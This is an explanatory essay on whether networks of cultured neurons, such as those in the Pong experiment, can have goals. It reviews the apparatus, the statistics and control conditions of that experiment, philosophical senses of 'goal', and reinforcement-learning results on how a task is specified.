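# Whether a network of cultured neurons can have goals or know what it is trying to do

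## What cultured neurons are, and what it could mean for them to have a goal

Cultured neurons are nerve cells grown outside the body in a dish of warm nutrient fluid. Biologists have grown nerve tissue this way since Ross Harrison's experiments of 1910. For about twenty-five years, some have also connected the cells to computers, so that the cells' electrical activity steers something and the cells receive the result as electrical pulses. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* (Yaron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews cultures that moved a simulated animal, kept a simulated aircraft level and controlled the paddle in a simple version of the video game Pong. In some of these experiments, performance improved with practice.

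The improvement is puzzling because nobody can tell a dish of neurons the rules of a game. The neurons have no language, and no eyes to watch a demonstration. Nobody can program the rules in either. An engineer trains an artificial neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until it produces the desired output. Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, who run a remote-access laboratory at the Swiss company FinalSpark, point out in *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (2024) that living neurons can't be trained this way, because nobody can set their connections one at a time, and the way the network turns input into output is unknown and keeps changing. Whether a rising score means the cells are trying to do something depends partly on how the apparatus works and partly on what "trying" means.

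### The cells and the chip

For most of the field's history, the cells came from animals, usually rodent embryos. Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, took the hippocampus, a region important for memory, from rat embryos shortly before birth, loosened it with an enzyme, separated it into single cells and spread them over coated glass. This destroys the connections the cells had formed in the embryo. Researchers can instead turn ordinary cells from a donor's skin or blood into stem cells, which can become almost any tissue, and then steer these into becoming neurons. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, prefer stem cells because they multiply in the laboratory, whereas getting more neurons from animals means killing more animals. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and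 Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* reports that the Pong system has run on both human cells grown from stem cells and cells from mouse embryos.

A neuron has a small voltage across its membrane. When incoming signals push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires, producing an electrical pulse called a spike that lasts about a millisecond. The spike travels along the neuron's fibre to its junctions with other cells, called synapses. There the fibre releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell more likely to fire or, at inhibitory synapses, less likely.

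Neurons in a dish grow fibres and form synapses without instruction. In recordings that Yaron and colleagues reproduce, the cells fire more or less independently four days after plating. Large synchronised bursts appear after about a week, and by day sixteen the bursts range in size from many small ones to a few very large ones. Isolation may cause some of this bursting, since cortex in a living animal receives constant input and a culture receives almost none. Whatever its cause, the activity is present before anyone gives the culture a task, so the task has to work with it.

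An electrode array, a chip that forms the floor of the dish, connects the neurons to the computer. Its electrodes pick up the voltage changes when nearby neurons fire, and they can also deliver pulses that make nearby neurons fire. Older arrays have 60 electrodes spaced 200 micrometres apart. Newer ones have 26,400, spaced 17.5 micrometres apart, which is roughly the width of a neuron's cell body. In *Engineering Neuronal Network Connectivity Through Precise and Scalable Electrical Modulation*, Kumar, Bossard and colleagues (2026) used such a chip to stimulate a slice of mouse cortex and found direct responses only within about 35 micrometres of the stimulating electrode. Recording is coarser than the electrode count suggests, because their chip records from at most 1,024 electrodes at a time and a single electrode may pick up several neurons at once.

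If stem cells clump together instead of spreading over a surface, they assemble themselves into an organoid, a small ball of neural tissue. FinalSpark's organoids are about half a millimetre wide, sit on eight electrodes each, and last up to 100 days on the chip. Organoids cannot grow much larger than 4 millimetres, according to *Brain organoid model systems of neurodegenerative diseases*, and their tissue resembles a fetal brain more than an adult one. They also lack working blood vessels, so cells in the core die. *Engineering brain organoids for functional validation and translational applications* treats this as one of the main obstacles to better models. Kagan and colleagues warn against drawing a sharp contrast between flat cultures and organoids, because both vary so much in size and in the cells they contain.

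Both are very different from a brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) write in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that engineered networks do not fully reproduce its organisation into modules and levels. Two other differences probably matter more for goals. A culture has no body to feed or protect. At FinalSpark, pumps replace the nutrient fluid on a timer, so the cells do nothing to get it. A culture also has no senses except the electrodes, so a game reaches it only as a pattern of pulses at certain places and times.

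A brain also has machinery that marks some outcomes as good. Neurons in the midbrain release dopamine when something turns out better than expected, and the dopamine influences which connections change. A culture of cortical cells has no such system unless someone adds one. Jordan and colleagues tried a crude version. They put an inactive form of dopamine into the fluid and programmed an ultraviolet lamp to activate it when a fixed stimulation drew more spikes from an organoid. The number of spikes generally went up over 240 rounds and five hours, though they say a single experiment cannot show that the dopamine was the cause. Reumann, Krauditsch and colleagues (2023), in *In vitro modeling of the human dopaminergic system*, instead joined tissue resembling midbrain, striatum and cortex, regions that the dopamine system connects. This supplies some of the parts of a reward system but leaves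 open what would count as a reward for the tissue.

Yaron and colleagues write that without an organism around the cells, "goals" and "rewards" are either imposed from outside or emerge from very basic self-organising principles. Most of the dispute about cultures is over which of these happens.

### One turn of the loop

The experiments that raise the question all use a closed loop, in which the cells' activity changes a simulated world and that change alters the stimulation the cells receive. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into modules for stimulation, living tissue, interpretation and feedback. To see how these fit together, suppose a researcher wants a culture to keep a simulated cart near the centre of a track.

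1. The computer holds the state of the world: the cart is a little to the left of centre.
2. The encoder, a rule or program, turns that position into stimulation. It might send a pulse to the third of eight electrodes in a row, with electrodes further left standing for positions further left.
3. The pulse makes nearby neurons fire. Their activity spreads through whatever connections the network has and mixes with whatever the network was already doing.
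4. The decoder, another rule or program, counts spikes in two regions of the dish for a fraction of a second. More spikes in region A means a push to the right, more in region B a push to the left.
5. The computer applies the push, and the cart moves.
6. The feedback rule determines what stimulation follows success or failure. If the cart has hit the end of the track, for instance, the cells may receive a special pattern of pulses. Then the cycle starts again from the new position.

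A burst of spikes in region A becomes a push to the right only when the decoder converts it into one. The cells also receive no pulse that means "stay near the centre". That standard is part of the task specification, which determines the outcomes that count as success, and in this example a person typed it into the computer. The main views differ on whether the cells could contribute any of this specification themselves.

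Another FinalSpark experiment used an open loop. A program sent half-second trains of pulses to one electrode under an organoid, on a schedule that did not depend on what the cells did. The organoid's spontaneous activity changed enough for a simple classifier to distinguish recordings made before the pulses from those made after, with 95.5 per cent accuracy. But nothing in the experiment counted as success or failure, so it would make no sense to say that the organoid had got better at anything.

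*From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* compares the feedback rule to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from a numerical reward. The comparison holds for the rule but is weaker for the cells, because a dish of neurons comes with no algorithm like the one that changes a reinforcement-learning program so that it collects more reward. If one pattern of pulses changes the network in a useful direction and another does not, the reason has to lie in how neurons respond to pulses.

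Researchers disagree about how often closed loops have produced real learning. Kagan and colleagues judge that the early attempts at goal-directed behaviour were too fragile, or reported in too little detail, to show it. Kagan works for Cortical Labs, the company behind the Pong experiment, and so has some interest in that verdict. Yaron and colleagues, by contrast, see definitive evidence of training in an older experiment by Bakkum and colleagues, who got cultures to guide a simulated animal towards chosen areas.

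### How a network changes

For a score to rise and stay up, something in the cells presumably has to change. The usual candidate is plasticity, a lasting change in the connections between neurons caused by their activity. In its best-known form, the change depends on which neuron fires first. Bi and Poo found that a connection strengthened if the receiving neuron repeatedly fired within 20 milliseconds after the sending one, and weakened if it repeatedly fired within the 20 milliseconds before.

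After sixty repetitions, the strengthened connections were 48 per cent stronger on average and the weakened ones 18 per cent weaker. But the rule depends only on what two neurons do within a few thousandths of a second, not on the score, so a connection can strengthen as easily when the game is going badly as when it is going well. If practice improves play, the difference between good and bad play must somehow affect the synapses, and the obvious route is the stimulation that the feedback rule selects.

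Engineers cannot rely on the rule either. Kumar and colleagues imposed firing orders on 279 pairs of sites in rat cultures, slices of mouse cortex and mouse organoids, and detected a change in about 40 per cent of them. In the few pairs they followed for longer, the change lasted at least 90 minutes. Some pairs changed in the opposite direction to the one the rule predicts. Some failures probably occurred because the pulses did not make a neuron fire, which the team confirmed in some of the unsuccessful pairs. Others may have a biological cause, since the rule differs between kinds of synapse. *Timing to be precise?* lists several places, including the striatum, where the reversed order strengthens the connection.

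### Five things that "it has a goal" can mean

Someone who says that a culture has the goal of hitting the ball may be making any of these claims:

1. Its behaviour tends towards that outcome.
2. It corrects for disturbances that would prevent the outcome.
3. The outcome is its own, and not only its user's.
4. It represents the outcome: some internal state stands for hitting the ball and helps to guide what it does.
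5. It is aware of the outcome.

It's easy to slide from one to another, because in an adult human they usually come together. They don't have to.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees brings a room towards that temperature and turns the heating on if an open window cools the room. A heater on a timer would not respond to the change. The outcome is hardly the thermostat's own, though, because it is the householder who wants a warm room. If the householder turns the dial down to 12, the thermostat holds the room at 12 just as steadily. Yet the thermostat arguably represents the outcome, since the dial setting stands for the temperature the householder wants and helps determine when the heating comes on. Almost nobody thinks that a thermostat is aware of anything.

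A hungry rat in a laboratory has a goal of its own on nearly any account, because it wanted food before the experiment began. An experimenter who wants the rat to press a lever uses that goal by making food depend on the lever. The same behaviour can then serve both the experimenter's goal of getting the lever pressed and the rat's goal of eating. Whether the rat represents the food is a separate question. In a maze, it may turn left because it expects food there, or out of habit, because left turns have led to food in the past. To find out which, an experimenter could teach the rat somewhere else that this food now makes it ill, and then see whether it still turns left. If it does, the turn is probably a habit and isn't guided by a representation of the food as worth having.

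People can usually say what they are trying to do, and this is the ordinary evidence that they are aware of a goal. But people can also pursue an outcome without being aware of it, as when someone sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday and finds themselves halfway to the office. And they can be aware of a goal that their behaviour doesn't serve, as when a smoker sincerely wants to stop but keeps smoking.

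So the five claims don't come in a fixed order, with each one requiring the one before. The thermostat arguably has a representation without a goal of its own, and the rat that turns left out of habit may have a goal of its own without a representation. A culture's rising score is direct evidence only that its behaviour tends towards an outcome. To show that the culture corrects for disturbances, someone has to disturb it, for instance by moving the target or reversing the controls halfway through. Even a very high score can't show whether the outcome is the culture's own goal or the experimenter's. If hitting the ball is the experimenter's goal, a better question is whether anything does for the cells what food does for the rat at the lever.

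One view is that the culture has no goal of its own. The goal belongs to the experimenter, who built it into the apparatus, and the cells only supply material that can change. Supporters of active inference, the theory that living systems act to keep their sensory input close to what their internal model expects, answer that predictable input serves as the culture's goal. Others hold that a goal is whatever a system steers towards and defends against disturbance. On this view, having a goal is a matter of degree, and a culture may have a modest one. Some philosophers also require a history that explains why the system does what it does, or something that the system itself stands to lose. A final view, about knowledge, is that a system knows what it is trying to do only if it has a representation of the goal that it can use, and perhaps only if it is also aware of the goal.

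## What the Pong experiment did and found

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that connected flat cultures of mouse and human neurons to a simplified game of Pong. The researchers found that the cultures hit the ball more often after the first five minutes of play than during them. They call this goal-directed behaviour, though in their conclusion they describe it as "externally defined". They use "sentience" to mean responsiveness to sensory impressions, and whether the cells feel anything is a separate dispute.

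In a radio report carried by Michigan Public (2022), Kagan said the aim was to find out whether cells that "know the outcome of their actions" would change in a goal-directed way. The feedback was a pattern of pulses delivered to the cells after each hit or miss, so the result depends a lot on which pulses followed which events.

### The game and the electrodes

This version of Pong has one paddle and no opponent. A ball moves at a fixed speed and bounces off the walls and the paddle. A rally ends when the ball gets past the paddle. Each session lasts 20 minutes.

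The encoder used eight electrodes in a part of the chip that the team called the sensory area. The ball's position relative to the paddle determined which electrode pulsed. The pulse rate rose as the ball got closer, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall, and the cells received no other information about the court.

For the decoder, the team marked out two motor regions on the chip, each made of two separate patches. Every 10 milliseconds the software counted the spikes in both regions and moved the paddle up if one was more active, or down if the other was. The regions were in the same place for every culture, whereas some earlier experiments had fitted them to each culture's activity. A culture that fired in the wrong places would therefore have to change its activity to play well. However, most cultures fire more on one side than the other, which would send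 the paddle straight to one wall, so the software rescaled each region's activity towards a common target of 20 spikes a second.

The feedback rule worked as follows:

- After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. Then the game went on.
- After a miss, the electrodes delivered 5 pulses a second for four seconds, at random places and times and at twice the usual voltage. Four seconds of silence followed, and then the software served a new ball in a random direction.

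The team chose the higher voltage because it should make neurons fire whatever state they are in. A miss changed the cells' input in several ways. The pulses became stronger and irregular, then stopped, and then the ball reappeared in a different place.

Kagan and colleagues reached this design through three rounds of pilot studies. Cultures played better in the last round than in the first two, and the team attributes this to the richer information about the ball's position. That's plausible, but the team also changed the decoder between rounds. In the second round, an algorithm switched between several layouts of the motor regions according to how many balls the cultures returned with each, and the team then adopted the layout it had chosen most often.

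In the pilots, the team also found that the software was registering some of its own pulses as spikes, although it was supposed to ignore their electrical trace. A pulse that encoded the ball's position could therefore register as activity in a motor region and move the paddle without any help from the cells. For the main experiment, the software ignored all motor activity whenever it sent a pulse.

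### What changed with practice

The main comparison covered 399 sessions in five groups:

- human neurons (138 sessions with 11 cultures)
- mouse neurons (101 sessions with 9 cultures)
- chips that held nutrient medium but no cells (80 sessions on 6 chips)
- resting cultures, whose activity moved the paddle but which received no stimulation (42 sessions with 20 cultures)
- a simulated paddle that moved according to random noise (38 sessions)

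The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the remaining fifteen. They used three measures: the average number of hits per rally, the share of serves that the paddle missed outright, and the number of long rallies (more than three hits). Only the groups with living neurons that received stimulation improved, and they improved on all three measures.

Comparisons with the controls were less uniform. In the last fifteen minutes, both human and mouse cultures had longer average rallies than every control group. This was the only measure on which both kinds of culture clearly beat the chips without cells. Human cultures also missed fewer serves than every control group, but mouse cultures did not miss significantly fewer than the chips without cells. Mouse cultures had more long rallies than every control group, while human cultures had significantly more only than the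 noise-driven paddle.

### How large the improvement was

The p-value for the human cultures' average rally was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. This is the probability of a difference at least that large if practice had no effect. It is a poor measure of how much better the cultures played, because with enough sessions even a tiny improvement gives a very small p-value.

A standardised effect size is more useful here. It divides the average improvement by the spread of improvements across sessions. In a before-and-after comparison, this equals the t statistic divided by the square root of the number of sessions. For rally length, t was 10.44 over 138 sessions with human neurons and 6.15 over 101 sessions with mouse neurons, which gives effect sizes of about 0.89 and 0.61, conventionally considered large and medium. But the effect size can be large even when play is still poor, because it compares the average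 improvement only with how much improvement varied between sessions.

The raw scores are much less impressive. *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?*, Cognitive Wonderland's commentary on the company's work, estimates from the study's figures that the average rally rose from 0.7 to 0.9 hits before learning to 1.0 to 1.1 after, and that missed serves fell from 50 to 55 per cent to 48 to 50 per cent. The same laboratory later published exact averages for a somewhat larger set of sessions, 174 with human cells and 110 with mouse cells, in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024), which compared cultures with learning programs. The table combines these averages with the p-values and effect sizes for the 2022 sessions. The later paper defines a long rally as three or more hits.

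| Measure | Cells | Minutes 0–5 (2024) | Minutes 6–20 (2024) | p-value (2022) | Effect size (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | Human | 0.65 | 0.85 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.89 |
| Hits per rally | Mouse | 0.72 | 0.85 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.61 |
| Missed serves | Human | 54.4% | 49.3% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.51 |
| Missed serves | Mouse | 53.3% | 50.2% | 0.008 | 0.27 |
| Long rallies | Human | 4.5% | 10.4% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.88 |
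| Long rallies | Mouse | 7.3% | 12.0% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.55 |

The commentary's figures for missed serves fit the table well, but its rallies are longer. Rally lengths are easier to compare when converted into the chance of hitting a single ball. Suppose the paddle hits each ball with the same probability p. A rally of exactly k hits, followed by a miss, then has probability pᵏ(1 − p), and the average rally length is p/(1 − p). An average of 0.8 hits therefore means that the paddle hits 44 per cent of balls, and an average of 1.05 means 51 per cent. The later averages for human cells, 0.65 and 0.85, convert to 39 and 46 per cent.

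The sources give different figures for how well the cultures played. The two papers may use different methods of averaging sessions, or serves may be easier to hit than returns. But the figures for improvement are roughly similar: across the cells and measures reported, practice added between three and seven hits per hundred balls.

Khajehnejad and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 82 per cent for human cultures and 51 per cent for mouse cultures, but the average rally in their table grew by only 31 and 19 per cent. The figures probably differ because the researchers calculated a percentage for each session and then averaged those percentages. A session that goes from 0.2 to 0.8 hits per rally counts as a 300 per cent improvement, and a few such sessions raise the average considerably.

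Cognitive Wonderland also points out how easy the task is. The paddle only has to move up when the pulses come from an electrode that stands for "above" and down when they come from one that stands for "below". A programmer could write this rule as a single conditional statement, and because the ball seems to travel more slowly than the paddle, a paddle that followed it might never miss. The cultures ended up hitting about half the balls, but a paddle under no useful control hits nearly half because of its size.

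An improvement this small also can't be seen in a single session. Cultures played about 69 rallies in 20 minutes, so about 17 in the first five. If a player has a fixed 45 per cent chance of hitting each ball, its average hits per rally over 17 rallies will still vary by about 0.3 between sessions through luck alone, which is more than the improvement. Luck also produces some long rallies, so a video of a culture playing well is weak evidence. If a tenth of rallies are long, a typical session contains about seven that could be picked for the video.

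### Three kinds of feedback

The cultures might have improved simply because they had been receiving the ball's position for a while. To test this, Kagan and colleagues ran another 486 sessions, three a day for three days, under three different feedback rules:

- *Stimulus.* The rule was the same as in the main experiment.
- *Silent.* After a miss, all stimulation stopped for as long as the random pulses would have lasted, and then the ball restarted in a random direction. Hits produced no special pulse.
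- *No feedback.* A ball that got past the paddle bounced off the wall behind it and carried on. The cells still received its position, but hits and misses brought no pulses of their own and no restart.

The authors scored each session as a percentage increase over the culture's resting performance. Average rallies grew significantly longer over the session only in the Stimulus condition (t = 7.48, p = 2 × 10⁻¹²). If all 27 cultures in that condition completed their nine sessions, the effect size is about 0.5, somewhat smaller than in the main experiment. In the last fifteen minutes, Stimulus cultures did better than Silent ones, which in turn did better than those with no feedback by a smaller margin.

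This comparison is the best evidence in the study that feedback matters. The No-feedback cultures had the same information about the ball and the same time to practise, but they didn't improve. The comparison doesn't show which part of the feedback made the difference, because the Silent condition removed both the regular pulse after a hit and the random pulses after a miss. The games also differed slightly. With no feedback the ball never restarts, so a paddle that hardly moves could meet the same path again and again, which might change the score without any difference in skill.

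The team had based the feedback on active inference. In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, said it was not yet clear whether the cells had acted to make their input predictable, as that theory proposes, or had responded to some other aspect of the signals.

### Other explanations for the improvement

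The p-values are too small because the analysis treats every session as independent. The p-value for human rally length matches t = 10.44 with 137 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of sessions, but those sessions came from only 11 cultures. Sessions with the same culture probably resemble one another. In the worst case, every session with a given culture would show the same improvement, so the effective sample size would be 11, and an effect size of 0.89 would give a p-value of about 0.015. For the mouse cells, with nine cultures and an effect size of 0.61, it would be about 0.10. The correct p-values are probably well below these, because chance has a large effect on the result of a single session. The human result would most likely remain significant under a stricter analysis, but the mouse result is less certain.

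The human cultures began below chance. In the first five minutes they had shorter rallies than the mouse cultures, the chips without cells and the noise-driven paddle, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the level of a player with no skill. Khajehnejad and colleagues ran learning programs on the same game, and their early scores give a rough estimate of that level. Most averaged about 0.7 hits per rally in the first few minutes, when the programs had barely begun to train. Human cultures went from 0.65 to 0.85, so perhaps a quarter of their gain was reaching that level. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells at first controlled the paddle badly, or were exploring. The sudden start of stimulation could also disturb the network, and play could recover as the network settles.

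Control experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. Chips without cells didn't improve, and neither did chips covered with human kidney cells, which produce no spikes, so the electronics alone did not produce the improvement. The cultures also didn't do better just by moving the paddle more. The noise-driven paddle moved more than any other and played no better than the other controls, and paddle movement did not correlate significantly with rally length. Cultures that missed more serves had fewer long rallies, whereas a paddle stuck in one corner might miss most serves and still produce a few long rallies. The overall firing rate also stayed level during play.

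None of these controls gave living neurons the same pulses without the link to their play. The resting cultures received no stimulation, and the other controls had no neurons. A better control would leave the encoder unchanged but deliver the feedback pulses according to another culture's hits and misses. If cultures still improved, the pulses would be helping for a reason unrelated to their own success. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that stimulation differed between their conditions, call their conclusions about the closed loop tentative for that reason, and propose decoupled stimulation as a future experiment.

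This could happen if steady stimulation broke up the cultures' synchronised bursts, whether or not it followed success. Isolated cultures tend to fire in such bursts, and when both motor regions fire together, their effects on the paddle cancel out. Breaking up the bursts would leave the paddle freer to move. The correlation between the two regions fell during the first five minutes of play and then levelled off, but this is thin evidence, since time explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in that correlation. Two results are evidence against the explanation: the noise-driven paddle moved freely and gained nothing, and the No-feedback cultures received steady stimulation and did not improve. But those cultures never received the strong random pulses or the pauses, so their failure to improve is not conclusive.

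The cultures clearly improved within a session, but the researchers did not find robust improvement across days, and they say the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time. They consider this unsurprising, because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory. This pattern doesn't settle whether the cultures learned either, because it could come from learning followed by forgetting or from a network that is disturbed at the start of every session and then recovers.

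Swapping the "up" and "down" regions mid-session would help to tell these two explanations apart, but the experiment did not include this test. If the cells had learned to move the paddle towards the ball, the swap would send it the wrong way, and the score should fall below chance before recovering. If the paddle had merely become freer to move, the swap should make little difference.

The team did not randomise the experiments, and the investigators knew which condition they were running, although they hid the labels where possible before the final analysis. They argue that experimenter bias could not influence such a controlled environment. This is reasonable for the scoring, which a computer did, but healthier cultures could still have ended up in one condition. That matters because cultures that fired more had longer rallies, and those with very lopsided activity never played above the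 level of the controls. In the preprint of *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2021) disclosed that Kagan and one other author had an interest in related patents. However, the team has made its recordings, game data and code public, so other researchers can redo the analysis culture by culture.

Outside scientists mostly accepted the finding, and any disagreement was about its significance. Steve Potter, whose group reported goal-directed learning in rat cultures in 2008, told Scientific American that the new work used more sophisticated technology and analysis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones said the study was robustly conducted but its results were unsurprising, because networks in the brain also change their firing in response to input and feedback. Spires-Jones described the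 cultures' behavior as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

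## The view that the goal belongs to the experimenter

Someone can accept that the cultures got better at Pong and still deny that they were trying to play it. On this view, the researchers wanted the paddle to meet the ball and wrote software that favoured this outcome, while the neurons were just material that the software could change. People with quite different opinions of the research have said something close to this.

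The neurologist Steven Novella holds this view. He found the Pong study interesting but badly overhyped, and in *Brain Cells Playing Pong* (2022) he called the game "essentially just a metaphor" for what happened in the dish. He added that the network never had any idea what it was doing, and that a computer could probably have displayed the same inputs and outputs in hundreds of other ways.

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz trained organoids grown from mouse stem cells to balance a simulated pole on a cart. In Technology Networks' *Brain Organoids Can Be Trained To Solve a Goal-Directed Task*, Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who had no part in the work, says the tissue has no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain and "no goals to pursue". He meant this as praise, because feedback could still push the tissue towards solving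 a real control problem. His remark is consistent with the article's title as long as "goal-directed" means only that the behaviour tends towards an outcome.

Kagan, who led the Pong study, partly agrees. In *Meet The Neuroscientist Teaching Neuron's in a Dish to Play Video Games*, an interview with the YouTube channel thegiantsshoulder, Kagan said that the cells had changed their activity to make their surroundings more predictable, and that they looked as if they were playing Pong "from our perspective not the cell's perspective". So Kagan denies that Pong was the cells' aim but credits them with another aim, predictable input. Later in the interview, though, Kagan said that the cells would "understand", in the most primitive sense, that their task was to move the paddle to hit the ball. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier remark, which fits the experiment better because the cells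 received nothing that would distinguish a paddle from anything else.

### Where the rules of Pong are

The apparatus contains Pong in four places: the encoder, the decoder, the feedback rule and the reset.

The encoder determines what the culture receives about the game. The team could have encoded the ball's speed, for example, but didn't. Kagan says in the interview that they borrowed the design from animals. The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, and the cells that serve a rodent's whiskers fire faster the more a whisker moves, so the team used the place of stimulation to encode position and the pulse rate to encode distance. Evolution and development determine where these maps are in an animal, but Kagan says the choice of where to stimulate the dish was "pretty arbitrary".

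The decoder determines what counts as an action, since nothing about a spike itself makes it a push on a paddle rather than a turn of a wheel. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the experiment, notes that the team defined the sensory area and the motor region in advance. Kagan says that all the cells were of the same type and that the areas got their names from how the team used them. Other laboratories have read spikes differently. According to the review *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*, some turn the firing rate into the speed of a robot's wheels, and others take the average location of the active neurons as the position of a robot arm. In the aircraft experiment that Yaron and colleagues review, the activity set pitch and roll.

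The feedback rule determines which outcomes count as good. Suppose Kagan's team had sent the random pulses after hits and the regular ones after misses. If the pulses work the way the team thinks, practice would then have made the cultures worse at Pong, which could also be described as getting better at avoiding the ball.

The reset determines what counts as one attempt and when it has failed. In the No-feedback sessions, which had no reset, a miss existed only in the researchers' records. In the pole experiment, the software also determines whether performance has improved. An episode ends when the pole drops. The software then compares the average balancing time over the last five episodes with the average over the last twenty. If the recent average is no better, the software sends the organoid training pulses at sites that a learning algorithm selects, but it never sends either average.

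A programmer could work out from these four pieces of code alone that they describe a paddle game, but a biologist couldn't work this out from the cells alone, even with a complete map of every synapse. Training might leave a trace, such as stronger connections from the electrodes that stand for "above" to the region that moves the paddle up. But the biologist couldn't tell that these connections have anything to do with "up", because that depends on the decoder.

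Novella's word "metaphor" is therefore slightly too strong. The experiment would work without the picture on the monitor, but not without the simulated ball, whose path determines when the pulses arrive. Pong is a real structure in the experiment, and it's in the computer. The computer doesn't want the ball returned either. The researchers do, and the software contains a specification that keeps working when they are away.

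### Swapping the regions and renaming the game

Suppose the ball is above the paddle, so an electrode that stands for "above" delivers a pulse. Over the next 10 milliseconds, the software counts three spikes in region A and one in region B. More spikes in A means "up", so the paddle rises and hits the ball.

Suppose a researcher swaps the labels of the two regions just before the count. The same four spikes now send the paddle down, and it misses the ball. A culture that played well by responding to "above" with activity in A now plays terribly, and would need to respond with activity in B instead. The researcher has reversed what counts as playing well by editing a line or two of a program. The cells will probably change later, because their activity now has different consequences. But at the moment of the swap every neuron and synapse is exactly as it was, so whatever made A the right response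 can't have been in the dish.

An experimenter could rename the game without changing the pulses the cells receive. The height of the ball could stand for the pitch of a note, its distance for the time until the note is due, and the height of the paddle for the pitch of a singer's voice. A hit would then be a note sung in tune. The computer would do the same calculations and send the same pulses at the same times, but the culture would be described as learning to sing. No measurement of the cells, however detailed, could show whether they were "really" playing the original game or singing.

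I think of these as two different arguments, and they have different limits.

Both arguments succeed against the claim that the cells have the goal of playing Pong, but neither shows that they have no goal. Renaming the ball doesn't change which activity brings on random pulses, so a culture that had the goal of avoiding those pulses would have it under either name. It would also keep that goal through the swap and only need a new way of achieving it. Similarly, if an experimenter rewires a rat's box so that the left lever gives food instead of the right one, the rat's task changes before anything in the rat does, but nobody concludes that the rat has no goal.

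Contributors to The Philosophy Forum had a similar dispute in a thread that Srap Tasmaner (2022) opened as *DishBrain and the free energy principle in Neuron*. Banno argued that the cells had only avoided white noise, and that the experimenters had turned this into a game. SophistiCat pointed out that a human player's brain also depends on connections to the screen, though different ones. SophistiCat is right. Eyes turn light into spikes and muscles turn spikes into movement, so relying on an external encoder and decoder can't disqualify the culture from having a goal.

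If someone secretly reverses a person's controls, the person still wants to hit the ball and looks for a new way to do it, because the standard of success was in the person's head. Reversing the feedback would show the difference between a player and a culture more clearly. A keen player might keep hitting the ball even if every hit produced an unpleasant noise. A culture presumably wouldn't, because as far as anyone knows a hit affects it only through the pulses.

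### What a task specification is

So far "task" has meant whatever the researchers had in mind. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) make the idea more exact for reinforcement learning in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learning program, Bob, to do something. They distinguish the task from the signal that would get Bob to do it, and they treat reward only as the signal.

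To define the task itself, they use the notion of a policy, a rule that gives the learner's action in every situation it could be in. They propose three definitions:

- *A set of acceptable policies.* Alice divides all policies into good enough and not good enough. In Pong, she might accept every policy that never misses.
- *An ordering of policies.* Alice ranks policies, and may leave some pairs unranked. A policy that hits 60 per cent of balls could rank above one that hits 50 per cent, and both above one that hits none.
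- *An ordering of trajectories.* A trajectory is the record of a single run over a fixed number of steps: which situations came up and what the learner did in each. Alice might rank a minute of play with ten hits above a minute with three, whatever policy produced them.

An experimenter can define a task without mentioning what the learner is made of or what it wants. In the Pong experiment, the researchers scored the cultures, the chips without cells and a randomly moving paddle on the same game, so all of them had the same task. A system can therefore have a task even if nobody would credit it with a goal.

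The signal comes in when Alice has to get the task across. A standard reward function gives a number for each combination of situation and action, without regard to what happened earlier. Bob tries to maximise the expected total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with γ between 0 and 1.

A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set has the highest possible V from the starting point and every other policy has a lower V.

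Some very simple tasks can't be expressed this way. In a version of one of Abel and colleagues' examples, Bob goes back and forth between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button. Alice wants him to press a different colour in each room, and doesn't mind which colour he presses in which room. Red then blue has to score higher than red then red, so blue must score higher than red in the second room. But blue then red also has to score higher than blue then blue, so red must score higher than blue in the second room, and no set of numbers can meet both requirements.

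The right button in one room depends on the policy in the other, and a standard reward cannot represent that dependence, but richer signals can. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that reward machines, which give rewards that depend on a record of earlier events, can express a task of this form. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards made of several numbers instead of one can capture any set of deterministic policies.

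Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly which goals a standard reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between possible histories. A reward can express such a preference if and only if the preference satisfies the four usual axioms of rational choice and a fifth about time. Roughly, the fifth allows an earlier event to weaken a preference between two continuations but not to reverse it. Alice's preferences in the two-button task break this rule, because she prefers blue after red and red after blue.

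Pong doesn't have this problem, because a reward of 1 for each hit would communicate the task. The two-button task shows that a task is separate from the signal used to communicate it, since what Alice wants is clear but no standard reward can communicate it. The separation is wider in the dish. Abel and colleagues assume that Bob maximises whatever reward Alice gives him, but there is no guarantee that neurons do the same.

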